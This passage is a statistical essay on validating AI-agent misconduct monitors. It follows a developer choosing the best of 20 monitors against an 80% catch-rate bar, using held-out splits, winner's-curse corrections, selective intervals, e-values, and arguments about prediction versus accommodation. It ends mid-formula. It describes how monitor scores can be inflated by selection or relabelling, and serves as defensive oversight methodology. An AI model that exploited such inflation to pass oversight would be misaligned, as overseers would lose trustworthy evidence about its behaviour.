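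Harrell (2017) warns in *Split-Sample Model Validation* that a new random split would often give a noticeably different result when a dataset has fewer than about 20,000 people. Researchers disappointed with the first split may try another and not report the first. He adds that a split validates only one example of the models the process could have produced. If researchers then recombine the data to build a better model, the new model has not been validated. The developer would face the same problem if it validated a monitor on the held-out half and then chose again using all 200 transcripts, because it might choose a different monitor.

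Harrell and Steyerberg prefer resampling, which repeats the whole model-building process on different selections from the same data. Cross-validation is one form, and the bootstrap is another. The bootstrap draws random samples from the data with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. In 2001, Steyerberg and colleagues compared these methods with splitting the sample. They found that split samples gave overly pessimistic and highly variable estimates, while the bootstrap gave stable estimates with little bias.

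Faraway agrees with much of this. He says that splitting data purely for validation will almost surely make predictions worse, because it leaves fewer cases for building the model. His blog post *Is data splitting good for you?* compares it to asking a car dealer to drive a new car for 10,000 miles to prove that nothing is wrong with it, which reassures the customer but means the car is no longer new. He makes an exception for analysts who must prove a model's quality to someone else, as in prediction competitions or under some regulations. A developer that has to convince a regulator or its own safety board may well be in this position. Harrell accepts a similar exception when another researcher holds the test data.

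The main reply to the medical argument is that resampling works only if a computer can repeat the search. Faraway explains that the analyst must specify the whole selection process in advance and automate it, which leaves no room for human judgement. An engineer who reads a monitor's mistakes and thinks of a better instruction cannot repeat that process on hundreds of resamples as if seeing each one for the first time. A split allows any kind of search, as long as the engineer never sees the held-out cases.

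Researchers often leave even automated steps out of their resampling. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, a review of 308 models, found that only 25 of 110 cross-validated models and 9 of 38 bootstrapped ones either repeated every selection step or had no need to select predictors. The other models' scores could have been inflated. The review doesn't support splitting, though, because its standard for adequate validation also ruled out random splits.

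The medical complaint about wasted data is weaker for the developer than for a doctor. A clinical model learns from every patient in the training set, whereas the monitors are already finished, and choosing among them on half the transcripts loses less than a point. The complaint about noisy results still applies. If the monitors were complete before anyone saw the 200 transcripts, a computer could also repeat the choice easily, so the reply about human search would not support splitting.

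### How large should the held-out share be?

Faraway recommends an equal split as a default because his simulations showed no clear winner among the fractions he tried. McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, reach a different answer for models that need training. A larger held-out set leaves fewer cases to train on, so the model gets worse, but it also makes the test score more reliable. When the random errors in the data are symmetric and equally variable, the uncertainty of the score is:

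variance of the measured loss = 4σ²/m × model error

Here m is the number of held-out cases, σ² is the variance of the noise that no model could predict, and the model error is the average squared gap between the model's predictions and the noise-free true values. McAlinn and Takanashi choose the m that minimises the sum of the model error and this variance.

Across five datasets of 167 to 32,561 cases, the method's best held-out share was mostly between 5% and 25% of the data, and never half. One dataset, for predicting the age of abalone (a kind of shellfish), had 4,177 cases. With σ² set at 1, the best held-out set there was 951 cases for a simple linear model but only 450 for a random forest, a more complex method that combines many decision trees and benefits more from extra training data. The true value of σ² is rarely known, so the researcher has to assume one. Lowering it from 1 to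 0.01 cut the linear model's best held-out set to 221 cases.

These shares are small because training also needs data, but the developer's monitors need no training. The table compares different splits for the 20 monitors, again assuming that true catch rates vary by 5 points and errors are independent.

| Transcripts for selection | Transcripts held out | True catch rate of the chosen monitor | Standard error of its held-out score |
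|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 88.0% | 7.3 points |
| 160 | 40 | 87.9% | 5.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 87.3% | 3.3 |
| 40 | 160 | 85.8% | 2.8 |

Increasing the held-out set from 40 transcripts to 100 lowers the catch rate by 0.6 points and reduces the standard error by almost 2 points. Increasing it further to 160 lowers the catch rate by another 1.5 points and reduces the standard error by only 0.5. An equal split is therefore reasonable here, while the common practice of holding out a fifth would produce a good monitor but an imprecise estimate of its catch rate.

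The best share of data to hold out also depends on what the held-out score is for. In Gelman's (2016) *How best to partition data into test and holdout samples?*, a reader suggests exploring on a small sample and keeping a larger one for checking, since a good result may fail on a small held-out set by chance. Gelman is not sure about this, but replies that a lot depends on how much of the decision people make at the checking stage. The developer will decide whether to deploy by comparing one score with an 80% bar, so it has reason to hold out more data than it would for a rough check.

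### Reserving half the data for one final run

Researchers can combine resampling with a held-out half of the data, as Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) did in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*. They used survey data from birth to age 9 to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, such as school suspensions and household income. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, so the best score would have been badly inflated without some protection.

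The researchers had data on 4,242 families and used only 2,121 of them to develop their methods and produce the results in the manuscript. Within that half, they used nested cross-validation, in which inner rounds choose the best method and outer rounds test that choice on other cases. This protects against the winner's curse in the automated search. But the researchers had also repeatedly adjusted by hand how they prepared the data and which model settings they tried. Nested cross-validation couldn't repeat those adjustments, so any bias they caused would remain in the scores.

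The other 2,121 families are reserved to check for that bias. After hearing from reviewers and editors, Cantrell and colleagues plan to finalize all their modelling decisions and run the full procedure once on the reserved half. If the two halves give similar results, they will rerun the procedure on all 4,242 families and publish those results. Waiting until after peer review matters because reviewers often ask for changes, and any change made after seeing the reserved half would be influenced by it.

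The final run includes the families that shaped the researchers' choices, so it could reintroduce some bias. Agreement between the halves would be evidence that this bias is small. The plan suits a study that aims to measure how predictable lives are, because no one has to rely on a particular model afterwards. The developer could copy it by letting engineers refine the monitors on 100 transcripts and then testing the best one once on the other 100. The developer would have to keep that monitor, though, because repeating the selection on all 200 might pick one that was never tested on held-out transcripts.

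## Can all the data serve both steps if the score is corrected?

An even split lowers the catch rate by less than a point, but it leaves only 100 transcripts for validation. The developer could instead select and validate on all 200, then correct the result for the winner's curse. SAFE also reuses cases, but unlike the methods below, it doesn't correct for the distortion this causes.

As in the previous section, the 20 monitors' true catch rates vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and their errors are independent. The monitor that scores highest on all 200 transcripts has a measured catch rate of 90.7%, but its true rate is 88.1%.

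### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation selects a candidate in an inner loop and grades it in an outer loop. In the five-round check from the first section, the developer uses 160 transcripts to pick a winner in the inner loop and the other 40 to grade it in the outer loop. If the candidates still needed training, the developer would also cross-validate them within the 160.

The grades are fair only if the transcripts are independent draws from one source, which Arlot and Celisse identify as the general assumption behind cross-validation. The average is also slightly pessimistic, because each round selects on only 160 transcripts.

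The average measures the selection procedure, so it may not match any single monitor's catch rate. Suppose monitor A's true catch rate is 90% and monitor B's is 84%. If A wins three rounds and B wins two, the nested score will be around 87.6%.

The problem is worse if A wins all five rounds. The five parts add up to the full 200 transcripts, so a developer who treats the nested score as A's corrected catch rate is using exactly A's raw score, which still includes the winner's curse. Nested cross-validation is right on average only because, in other samples, the winner would vary between rounds and the nested score would be lower.

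Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, simulated experiments in which a company picks the best of several treatments and estimates its value. They tested cross-fitting, which is closely related to nested cross-validation. It selects a treatment on one part of the data, estimates its value on another, then swaps the parts and averages the estimates. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the treatments were equal or similar, but the uncorrected score did best when one treatment was much better than the rest. For choosing a treatment, rather than estimating its value, they recommend the uncorrected scores from all the data.

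They also warn that removing bias usually makes an estimate noisier. A company deciding whether to replace its current version may get an unbiased estimate that is too uncertain to base that decision on.

### Shrinking the winner's score toward the average

Shrinkage corrects the chosen monitor's own score. The developer averages the 20 scores, estimates what share of their variance is real, and keeps only that share of the winner's lead:

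corrected score = average + h × (winner's score − average)

As before, h = s²/(s² + e²). With a spread s of 5 points and a standard error e of 2.8, h is 25/(25 + 8), or 0.76. Multiplying by h shrinks the winner's lead from 10.7 points to 8.1, which lowers its score from 90.7% to 88.1%. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of √(s²e²/(s² + e²)), or about 2.5 points.

This kind of shrinkage assumes that the monitors' true catch rates are draws from one bell curve, so each monitor's score is informative about the others. Nineteen variants of one design and one entirely new design would not fit that assumption. If the new monitor were much better, shrinkage would pull its estimated catch rate down toward those of the variants for no good reason.

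The correction also depends on the assumed spread. The table shows the corrected values for an apparent score of 90.7% when the true spread is 5 points but the developer assumes a different one.

| Assumed spread | Corrected score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 80.0% | 8.1 points too low |
| 2 | 83.6% | 4.5 too low |
| 5 | 88.1% | None on average |
| 8 | 89.5% | 1.4 too high |

Assuming too small a spread could make the developer reject a good monitor, but assuming too large a spread is more dangerous because it could let a bad one pass. If all 20 monitors truly catch 76%, the best one will appear to catch about 81.6%. A developer who assumes a spread of 5 points would correct that to only 80.1%, and the monitor would still pass the 80% bar.

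The developer can estimate the spread from the 20 scores, though not precisely. If the true spread is 5 points, a typical estimate would fall between 3.8 and 6.0, which would put the corrected score between 86.9% and 88.8%. The estimate must also allow for correlated errors. At a correlation of 0.75, only 1.4 points of the standard error are specific to each monitor, so subtracting the full 2.8-point error would shrink the winner's score too much. Shrinkage cannot remove the error that all the monitors share, so even with the right spread, the total uncertainty would be about 2.8 points.

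### Intervals that allow for the choice

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of samples. The usual interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, no longer does so after selection. If all 20 monitors are equally good, the interval contains the winner's true catch rate only when the largest of the 20 errors is below 1.96 standard errors. The chance of that is 0.975 to the power of 20, or about 60%.

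One remedy is to widen all 20 intervals until they are all correct at once in 95% of samples. The developer can then pick any monitor for any reason, because that monitor's interval is already wide enough. For 20 independent scores, these simultaneous intervals extend 3.02 standard errors each way.

A conditional interval accounts for the fact that the monitor won. It contains the true catch rates that would make the monitor's score unsurprising, given that it had to beat the runner-up. If the runner-up is far behind, the win is little evidence of luck, and the result is close to the usual interval. If the runner-up is close, a mediocre monitor could easily have won by luck, so the interval extends further down. *Location Characteristics of Conditional Selective Confidence Intervals via Polyhedral Methods* (2025) shows the same pattern for test statistics: moderately strong results get lower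 estimates and wider intervals, while very strong ones barely change.

In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) developed conditional intervals and matching estimates that are equally likely to be too high or too low. They also proposed a hybrid, which *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) explains starts with very wide simultaneous intervals for all the candidates, then calculates a conditional interval assuming the wide one is correct. This prevents the extreme results that a near tie can otherwise produce. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains that this works because the interval doesn't have to extend very far if every score is reasonably close to its true value.

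The next table applies these methods to a winner scoring 90.7% and a runner-up 2.5 points behind. It uses a normal approximation with a standard error of 2.8 points throughout. For the hybrid, 0.5 percentage points of the 5% error allowance go to the wide intervals.

| Method | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval, uncorrected | 85.2% to 96.2% | 11.0 points |
| Simultaneous | 82.2% to 99.2% | 17.0 |
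| Conditional | 78.3% to 96.1% | 17.8 |
| Hybrid | 80.8% to 96.3% | 15.5 |

The conditional interval falls below the 80% bar, so it would not support deployment. If the runner-up were only one transcript behind, the conditional interval would reach down to about 32%, making it useless. The hybrid interval can never extend more than 10.4 points below the score.

By the same approximation, a held-out score from 100 transcripts would have an interval 15.7 points wide. Using all 200 transcripts with the hybrid therefore gives the developer almost no extra precision, but it does give them a slightly better monitor.

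The hybrid's shorter intervals come with a weaker guarantee. Its 95% guarantee holds on average over all the monitors that might have won, while a conditional interval's guarantee also holds for each possible winner separately. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) found that the hybrid's intervals compared very well with the alternatives in width. Berman and colleagues found them overly conservative, meaning they contained the true value more often than promised. These findings are compatible, since an interval can be shorter than the alternatives and still wider than necessary. Berman and colleagues note that overly conservative intervals may lead a manager to reject a beneficial change.

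### A correction based on e-values

*Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) uses e-values to allow any selection rule, including one that nobody has specified. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from data, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It can therefore reach 20 at most 5% of the time when the hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis.

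Researchers can convert a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true, into an e-value. Farzaneh and Simeone use the formula e = (1 − τ)p^(−τ), where τ is between 0 and 1. The conversion makes the test stricter. With τ at 0.5, an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of about 0.0006, far below the usual 0.05.

The method keeps m of K candidates and gives each one a band of plausible performance. Each band is wide enough to contain the true performance unless the e-value for that value reaches K/(δm), where δ is the error allowance. The share of the m bands that miss the true performance is then at most δ/K times the sum of all K e-values. Each e-value averages at most 1, so the expected share is at most δ. This bound doesn't depend on how the m candidates were chosen, so any selection rule is allowed.

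Each band covers a whole distribution of outcomes, such as how often a response takes longer than one second, two seconds and so on. At every point it extends above and below the observed share by:

band half-width = √(ln(2/q)/(2n))

Here n is the number of cases used for grading. Under a split, q equals δ. The e-value method can use every case for grading, but its q is smaller, namely the p-value that converts to an e-value of K/(δm). For choosing one of 20 monitors on 200 transcripts with δ at 10%, the formulas give these half-widths:

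| Method | Half-width |
|---|---|
| All 200 transcripts, uncorrected | 8.7 points |
| Half the transcripts held out | 12.2 |
| All 200 transcripts with e-values | 15.1 |

The developer would do better with an even split here. The e-value method gives a narrower band only when the held-out set would be less than about a third of the data. It compares better when developers keep many candidates, because the threshold K/(δm) is then lower. Both bands are wider than this problem requires, because they cover a whole distribution and the developer needs only one catch rate.

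Farzaneh and Simeone kept many candidates in their experiments. In a synthetic test, they ranked 2,000 regression models on as few as 20 cases and kept the best 1,000. For the model they plotted, the uncorrected band missed the true distribution, while the split and e-value bands contained it. Their formulas give half-widths of about 40 points for the e-value band and 39 for the band from an even split, although they describe the e-value band as markedly narrower.

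They also tested 43 ways of generating database queries with a Qwen2.5 language model, on questions from the Spider benchmark. They kept the best 30 using 50 questions and repeated the test on 100 random draws. The e-value method consistently guaranteed better performance than splits that held out 40%, 30% or 20% of the questions. According to the formulas, its half-width is 25 points, the same as an even split would have given, compared with 27, 32 and 39 points for those three splits.

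### Correcting benchmark scores after tuning

Developers who tune a language model's instructions often try many versions on benchmark questions and report the highest score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for this called SIREN. It starts after tuning, with a fixed shortlist of instructions and a pool of questions that the tuning did not use.

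SIREN randomly divides this pool in half ten times. Each time, it scores the shortlist on one half and gives every version a weight that rises with its score. It then grades the versions on the other half and takes the weighted average of those grades. The final estimate is the average over the ten splits, so every question can serve both steps, but never in the same split.

SIREN calculates an interval by randomly reweighting the questions 2,000 times and estimating how much the result would vary, without rerunning the tuning. The calculation includes each question's effect on the result through both the weights and the grades.

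Zhang and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They tuned each model by random search and with DSPy, a tool that optimises instructions automatically, at four budgets each. This gave 176 comparisons, with shortlists of 10 or 6 versions and more than 1,100 evaluation questions. Across the four combinations of subject and tuning method, the highest uncorrected score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points. SIREN also correctly showed whether tuning beat the default instructions in 167 comparisons, against 109 for the uncorrected score.

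These results favour SIREN because the reference value is calculated with SIREN's own weighting, which is nearly even. Each weight is proportional to the exponential of the score, with scores running from 0 to 1. If one of six versions scores 0.1 above the rest, it gets a weight of 18% and each of the others gets 16%. SIREN therefore estimates something close to the shortlist's average score, while most developers would deploy only the best version.

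For example, a model called Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on maths with the default instructions. SIREN gave the tuned shortlist 16.2%, so tuning appeared to have done harm, but the best tuned version had also scored 19.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with its own target, which is how well whatever that method would deploy performs on new questions. The average error was 0.22 points for the uncorrected score and 0.24 for SIREN, and each was right about the default in 165 of the 176 comparisons. The winner's curse was evidently small in these tests, probably because the shortlists were short and the question pools were large.

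For the 20 monitors, SIREN with these weights would give an estimate of about 80.2%, nearly 8 points below the true catch rate of the monitor the developer would deploy. Adjusting a setting called the temperature can put more weight on the top scorer, but the theory behind the intervals requires the weights to change smoothly. In simulations with near ties, 95% intervals contained the target only 89.8% of the time when the method always took the top scorer, compared with at least 93.7% under the smoother weighting.

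### Combining the candidates instead of choosing one

A developer can avoid the winner's curse by keeping all the candidates instead of selecting the best one. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, studied this option for judges, which are AI models that decide which of two responses is better. The usual practice is to keep only the most accurate judges. Li instead combined the votes of all the judges, weighting each vote based on the judge's accuracy.

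A judge that is right with probability p gets the weight ln(p/(1 − p)). The weight is zero for a judge that guesses at random and negative for one that is usually wrong, so a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time. Li proves that an extra judge cannot make the best possible prediction worse if every judge's reliability is known. In practice, the reliabilities must be estimated from labelled data, so the experiments tested whether the advantage remains when they are.

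Li tested the full panel and the five most accurate judges in the same way, on four benchmarks with known correct answers. In each of 100 random splits, Li used half of the pairs to estimate the judges' accuracy and calibrate the combined prediction (adjust its probabilities to match how often it is right). Li used the other half only for grading. The table reports the log score, which is lower for better predictions.

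| Benchmark | Pairs | Judges | Best five | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

The full panel won all four comparisons. It also beat the best three judges on every benchmark and the best ten on three of them. On LLMBar, the best ten matched or slightly beat the full panel, which Li attributes to two judges that performed worse than chance.

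More careful selection also sometimes tied with using every judge. One method started with the full panel and removed judges one at a time, checking the calibrated prediction at each step. It matched the full panel on all four benchmarks but kept most of the judges, for example 158 of 174 on RewardBench 2. Li also took one judge from each of nine model families on JudgeBench and tried all 511 possible panels. The winning panels averaged 4.5 judges and tied with using all nine.

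The result depended on calibration. Without calibration, selection was the better choice for a developer. The best three judges on JudgeBench were right 80.3% of the time with a log score of 0.501 on their raw predictions, while the full panel was right 73.9% of the time with a log score of 1.224.

The calibrated scores look suspiciously good. Each prediction that favours the wrong response adds at least 0.69 to the total, so with an average of 0.016, at most 2.3% of predictions can be wrong. Calibration only rescales the panel's combined score, so it is unlikely to raise the panel's accuracy from 73.9% to nearly 100%. It could do so if nearly all the correct answers had the same label, because the calibrated panel could then predict that label regardless of the judges' scores. In that case, the comparison would be weak evidence for keeping the weaker judges.

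Combining monitors doesn't remove the need for validation either. If the developer uses the 200 transcripts to set the weights, the combined monitor's score on those transcripts will be too high, which is why Li graded on separate pairs. But the developer could decide in advance to average the 20 suspicion scores with equal weights and set one threshold from ordinary traffic. This monitor wouldn't depend on the bad transcripts, so the developer could use all 200 to validate it without a correction. It would cost 20 times as much to run as a typical single monitor, and it might catch fewer bad transcripts than the best one.

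### What the developer has to write down

All the corrections need a complete list of the candidates. Nested cross-validation and conditional intervals also need an exact selection rule, because the developer has to repeat the rule or calculate how it affects the winner's score. Simultaneous intervals and the e-value method allow any choice from the list, even one based on an engineer's intuition.

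A list of finished monitors often leaves out the versions that were tried and discarded. Suppose an engineer tried five versions of the instructions for each of the 20 monitors and kept the one that scored best on the same 200 transcripts. If all 100 versions truly catch 80%, the 20 that remain will have an average measured catch rate of 83.3%. Shrinkage would then pull the winner's score toward 83.3% instead of 80%. Simultaneous intervals designed for 20 candidates would contain the winner's true catch rate only about 88% of the time.

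Changing labels by eye causes a different error. Say a monitor catches 176 of the 200 transcripts, or 88%. A reviewer rereads the 24 misses and decides that four were not really misconduct, which raises the catch rate to 176 out of 196, or 89.8%. The reviewer might have removed some of the 176 hits as well, but nobody reread them. Correcting the score for the number of candidates cannot fix this error. Reviewers would need to recheck both hits and misses without knowing which were which.

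Thresholds are safe as long as the developer sets them from ordinary traffic alone. If an engineer notices several bad transcripts just below the threshold and lowers it to catch them, the new threshold counts as another candidate and may push false alarms above the 1% limit.

Good records are not always enough to correct the score. A developer that saved all 100 versions could score them again and apply a correction for 100 candidates, which would work if the engineer had written every version before seeing the transcripts. But if the engineer wrote each version after reading what the previous one had missed, a different sample of transcripts would have led to different versions, and the correction does not account for those. Zhang and colleagues leave this kind of open-ended search to future work.

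## How much more does a success on new data prove than a success on data already used?

Even when open-ended rewriting rules out a correction, the developer can still test the finished monitor on transcripts that weren't used to write it. Most people would trust an 82% catch rate on those transcripts more than the same rate on transcripts the engineer read while writing the monitor. But some statisticians argue that the evidence is the same, since the monitor and the score are the same in both cases.

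Philosophers of science say that a theory accommodates data its author used to build it and predicts data its author did not use. Predictivism is the view that successful predictions support a theory more strongly than accommodations do.

### The dispute over prediction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill thought that such predictions impressed only the ignorant. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and that those grounds, not the timing, make it more credible. By the same reasoning, a monitor based on a sound account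 of how agents hide misconduct deserves more trust than one found by trial and error, even if both score the same.

Patrick Maher offered a thought experiment in 1988 that seems to favour prediction. One person watches 99 coin flips that show no obvious pattern, lists the results, and predicts that the next flip will be heads. Another person writes down the results of all 100 flips before the first one, gets the first 99 right, and has also put heads for the last. Both people give the same sequence, and the same 99 flips match it, yet we would trust only the second person about flip 100. Maher argues that this person almost certainly has a reliable method, because the chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹.

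Marc Lange changed the example so that the flips alternate between tails and heads. The two forecasts then seem about equally credible, although one person still predicted the flips and the other accommodated them. Anyone can see the pattern in the data, so it matters little how each person arrived at it. On this account, prediction is valuable as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or a real pattern. Philosophers call this position weak predictivism, and even some critics of predictivism accept versions of it.

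A more extreme position is that data used to build a hypothesis cannot support it at all. Ronald Giere argued that such data never had a chance of refuting the hypothesis. Colin Howson replied with the example of an urn containing an unknown proportion of black tickets. If someone draws many tickets and 30% are black, the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black comes from the draws, yet the draws support it very well. A developer who grades one monitor on 200 transcripts and reports its catch rate reasons in the same way.

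How much more a success on new data proves depends on whether the used data also selected the result. Deborah Mayo accepts that data can support a hypothesis built from them. But she objects to a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, because so many comparisons were likely to produce some strong correlations by chance. The highest score among 20 monitors could likewise be due partly to chance.

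### Why selection might not matter

To put numbers on this, suppose every monitor is either good, with a true catch rate of 80%, or bad, with a true catch rate of 60%. The developer grades each one on 100 transcripts. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a monitor's result if it is good, divided by the probability of the same result if it is bad. For a monitor that catches x transcripts:

likelihood ratio = (0.8/0.6)^x × (0.2/0.4)^(100 − x)

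The new odds that the monitor is good equal the earlier odds times this ratio. Each extra catch multiplies the ratio by about 2.7.

| Transcripts caught out of 100 | What the score supports |
|---|---|
| 66 | Bad, by 98 to 1 |
| 70 | Bad, by 1.9 to 1 |
| 72 | Good, by 3.7 to 1 |
| 74 | Good, by 26 to 1 |
| 80 | Good, by about 9,400 to 1 |

The formula doesn't include when the developer chose the monitor or how many others it tried. A score of 74 therefore favours "good" by 26 to 1, whether the developer named the monitor in advance or picked it as the best of 20. The statistician Philip Dawid defended this position in 1994, writing that for a Bayesian "the face-value approach is fully valid" (quoted in Rasines and Young, 2020, *Bayesian Selective Inference*). A Bayesian starts with probabilities for the possible answers, called a prior, and updates them as data arrive. The updated probabilities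 already take account of everything in the data, including which monitor scored highest.

Using the exact score takes the winner's luck into account. If all 20 monitors are bad and their errors are independent, the best one catches about 69 transcripts on average. A score of 69 favours "bad" by about 5 to 1, so someone who uses the exact score would not mistake a typical lucky winner for a good monitor.

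Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrates the point with simulated drug treatments. He drew the true effects of ten treatments from a known bell curve and added noise with four times the variance of the true effects. In 500 runs he picked a treatment at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the highest measured effect. The treatments picked as best had higher measured effects, but a given measured effect corresponded to the same average true effect in both groups. Each extra point of measured effect went with about 0.2 points of true effect, as theory predicted. Someone who knew a treatment's measured effect would learn nothing more about its true effect from hearing that it had measured best of the ten.

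*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) gives practical advice based on this idea, using the example of a programme for premature and low-birth-weight babies at eight sites. If the programme had no effect at any site, eight independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive, and 20 tests would have a 64% chance. The standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced the number of sites with a significant effect from seven to five.

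Gelman and colleagues object that such corrections widen every interval while ignoring the information each site's data provides about the others. They prefer to estimate all the effects in one model, which shrinks each estimate toward the average, and argue that the multiple comparisons problem can then disappear entirely. On this view, a developer with 20 finished monitors and all their scores would not need a held-out set. It should grade every monitor on every transcript and calculate the probability that each one is good.

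### What the other scores reveal

The argument depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the winner catches 74 transcripts and each of the other 19 monitors catches 65 or fewer, so those 19 are almost certainly bad. A developer who was certain beforehand that half of all such monitors are good would give the winner a 96% chance of being good. But this developer would also have to believe that the other 19 were all bad by coincidence, which has a probability of about one in half a million.

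A more sensible developer would admit that it doesn't know what share of monitors are good. If it starts by treating every possible share as equally likely, after seeing 19 bad monitors it should put the odds that another one is good at 1 to 20. The winner's score multiplies those odds by 26, which gives 1.3 to 1, or a probability of only 57%. The only difference from the earlier calculation is that the other scores now count as evidence about the whole pool.

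Senn makes the same change to his drug example by supposing that the treatments belong to a class of similar compounds whose average effect is unknown. The same measurement now leads to different estimates depending on whether the treatment was chosen at random or selected as the best. The best treatment's estimate also depends on how many others there were and how well they did. For someone who knows all the measurements, the fact that it was the best still doesn't change the estimate. Senn finds this dependence on the prior "disturbing", because data on one group of treatments may reveal little about how such groups vary.

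Dawid also warned, in a comment posted under Senn's *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013), that selection can greatly increase the influence of the prior, and that a conventional prior may lead to conclusions "you simply should not believe".

Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, measured how much a poor prior can distort results after selection. He simulated 100,000 true values, added noise to each, and selected the 932 that stood out most. He then calculated intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. With the correct prior, the intervals contained the true value for 888 of the 932 selected, or 95.3%. With a flat prior, which treats every possible value as equally plausible, they contained 95.1% of all 100,000 true values but only 65.4% of the selected ones.

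Rasines and Young explain that a flat prior, though it looks neutral, amounts to a strong assumption when someone selects the results. Suppose an analyst reports a measurement only if it is above zero. Selection does little harm if the true value is far above zero, because nearly every measurement qualifies. But if the true value is near or below zero, the reported measurements are mostly high by chance. A very wide prior puts most of its weight on values far from zero, so it implies that the analyst can mostly ignore selection.

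A developer with 20 scores and a rough idea of what monitors can do is in a better position than someone using a flat prior. The developer still needs all 20 scores and must allow for the errors the monitors share.

### What success on unseen cases shows

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) gives the best-known argument for valuing new data. Overfitting means matching the chance features of a sample in addition to its real pattern. If measurements contain errors, a curve that passes exactly through every point has fitted those errors, and it will predict new points badly. Success on new points is therefore evidence that the curve does not overfit the old ones.

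Their example compares two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny forms her theory on part of the data and accurately predicts the rest. Annie forms hers after seeing all of it. If we don't know what either theory says or how its author built it, Penny's success is a reason to expect her theory to predict better than Annie's. Annie may have worked just as carefully, but we can't tell that from how closely her theory fits data she had already seen.

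This advantage can disappear. Hitchcock and Sober see no difference if Penny and Annie propose the same theory, or if we can measure directly how much each theory overfits. One such measure is the Akaike information criterion:

estimated predictive accuracy = log probability of the data under the best-fitting version − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. A model with more parameters can usually fit a sample more closely, so the formula subtracts a penalty for each one. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it does nothing to guard against overfitting.

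In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus doubt that formulas can replace prediction in practice, because the criterion holds only under certain assumptions and scientists rarely have a complete view of their own theories and methods. Douglas and Magnus would use successful predictions to support the formal tools.

When a developer compares 20 finished monitors, the number of candidates plays much the same role as k. When an engineer has instead spent a month on open-ended revision, there is no such number. A pass on new transcripts is then the same kind of evidence as Penny's, and it is useful even to someone who knows nothing about how the engineer worked.

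*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) favours accommodation over prediction in one respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, it argues that accommodated data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated. A scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to make the results agree with it. Similarly, a developer that has promised its board a pass could be tempted to relabel the fresh transcripts its monitor misses. The developer can reduce this risk by having reviewers label the transcripts before anyone runs the monitor on them.

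### Counting the ways to get a pass

The two positions agree once the calculation includes how the result reached the reader. So far the reasoner has seen every score. Suppose instead that a regulator hears only that a monitor passed, meaning it caught at least 70 of 100 transcripts. A good monitor passes 99.4% of the time and a bad one 2.5% of the time. If the developer named one monitor in advance, a pass is therefore about 40 times as likely from a good monitor as from a bad one.

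If the developer tested 20 monitors and reported only the best, the regulator must consider the chance that any of the 20 would pass. If all 20 are bad and their errors are independent, at least one passes about 40% of the time. If at least one is good, a pass is almost certain, and the highest scorer will nearly always be a good one. The reported pass therefore favours a good winner over an all-bad pool by only about 2.5 to 1. On Giere's position, the pass would be worthless as evidence. A regulator who didn't know about the other 19 monitors would put the ratio at 40 to 1.

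The developer then tests the winner on 100 fresh transcripts. A bad monitor that got lucky on the old transcripts is no more likely to pass on the new ones, so a pass multiplies the odds by 40 no matter how the developer chose the monitor. The combined odds are about 100 to 1. The table compares several reports the regulator might receive.

| Report | Chance if every monitor is bad | Odds in favour of "good" |
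|---|---|---|
| One monitor, named in advance, catches at least 70 of 100 | 2.5% | 40 to 1 |
| The best of 20 catches at least 70 of 100 | 40% | 2.5 to 1 |
| The best of 20 catches at least 140 of 200 | 4.2% | 24 to 1 |
| The best of 20 passes on 100, then passes on 100 others | 1.0% | 100 to 1 |
| The best of 20 catches at least 145 of 200 | 0.3% | 330 to 1 |

The last three reports all use 200 transcripts. Splitting the transcripts gives better evidence than a pass mark of 140 on the full set, because a bad monitor has to be lucky twice. But raising the pass mark to 145 gives even better evidence, and a good monitor would clear it more than 99% of the time. When the list of candidates is known, the developer can get strong evidence from reused data by requiring a higher score.

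Rasines and Young write the selection into the likelihood with a general formula:

f(y | selected; θ) = f(y; θ) × p(y) / φ(θ)

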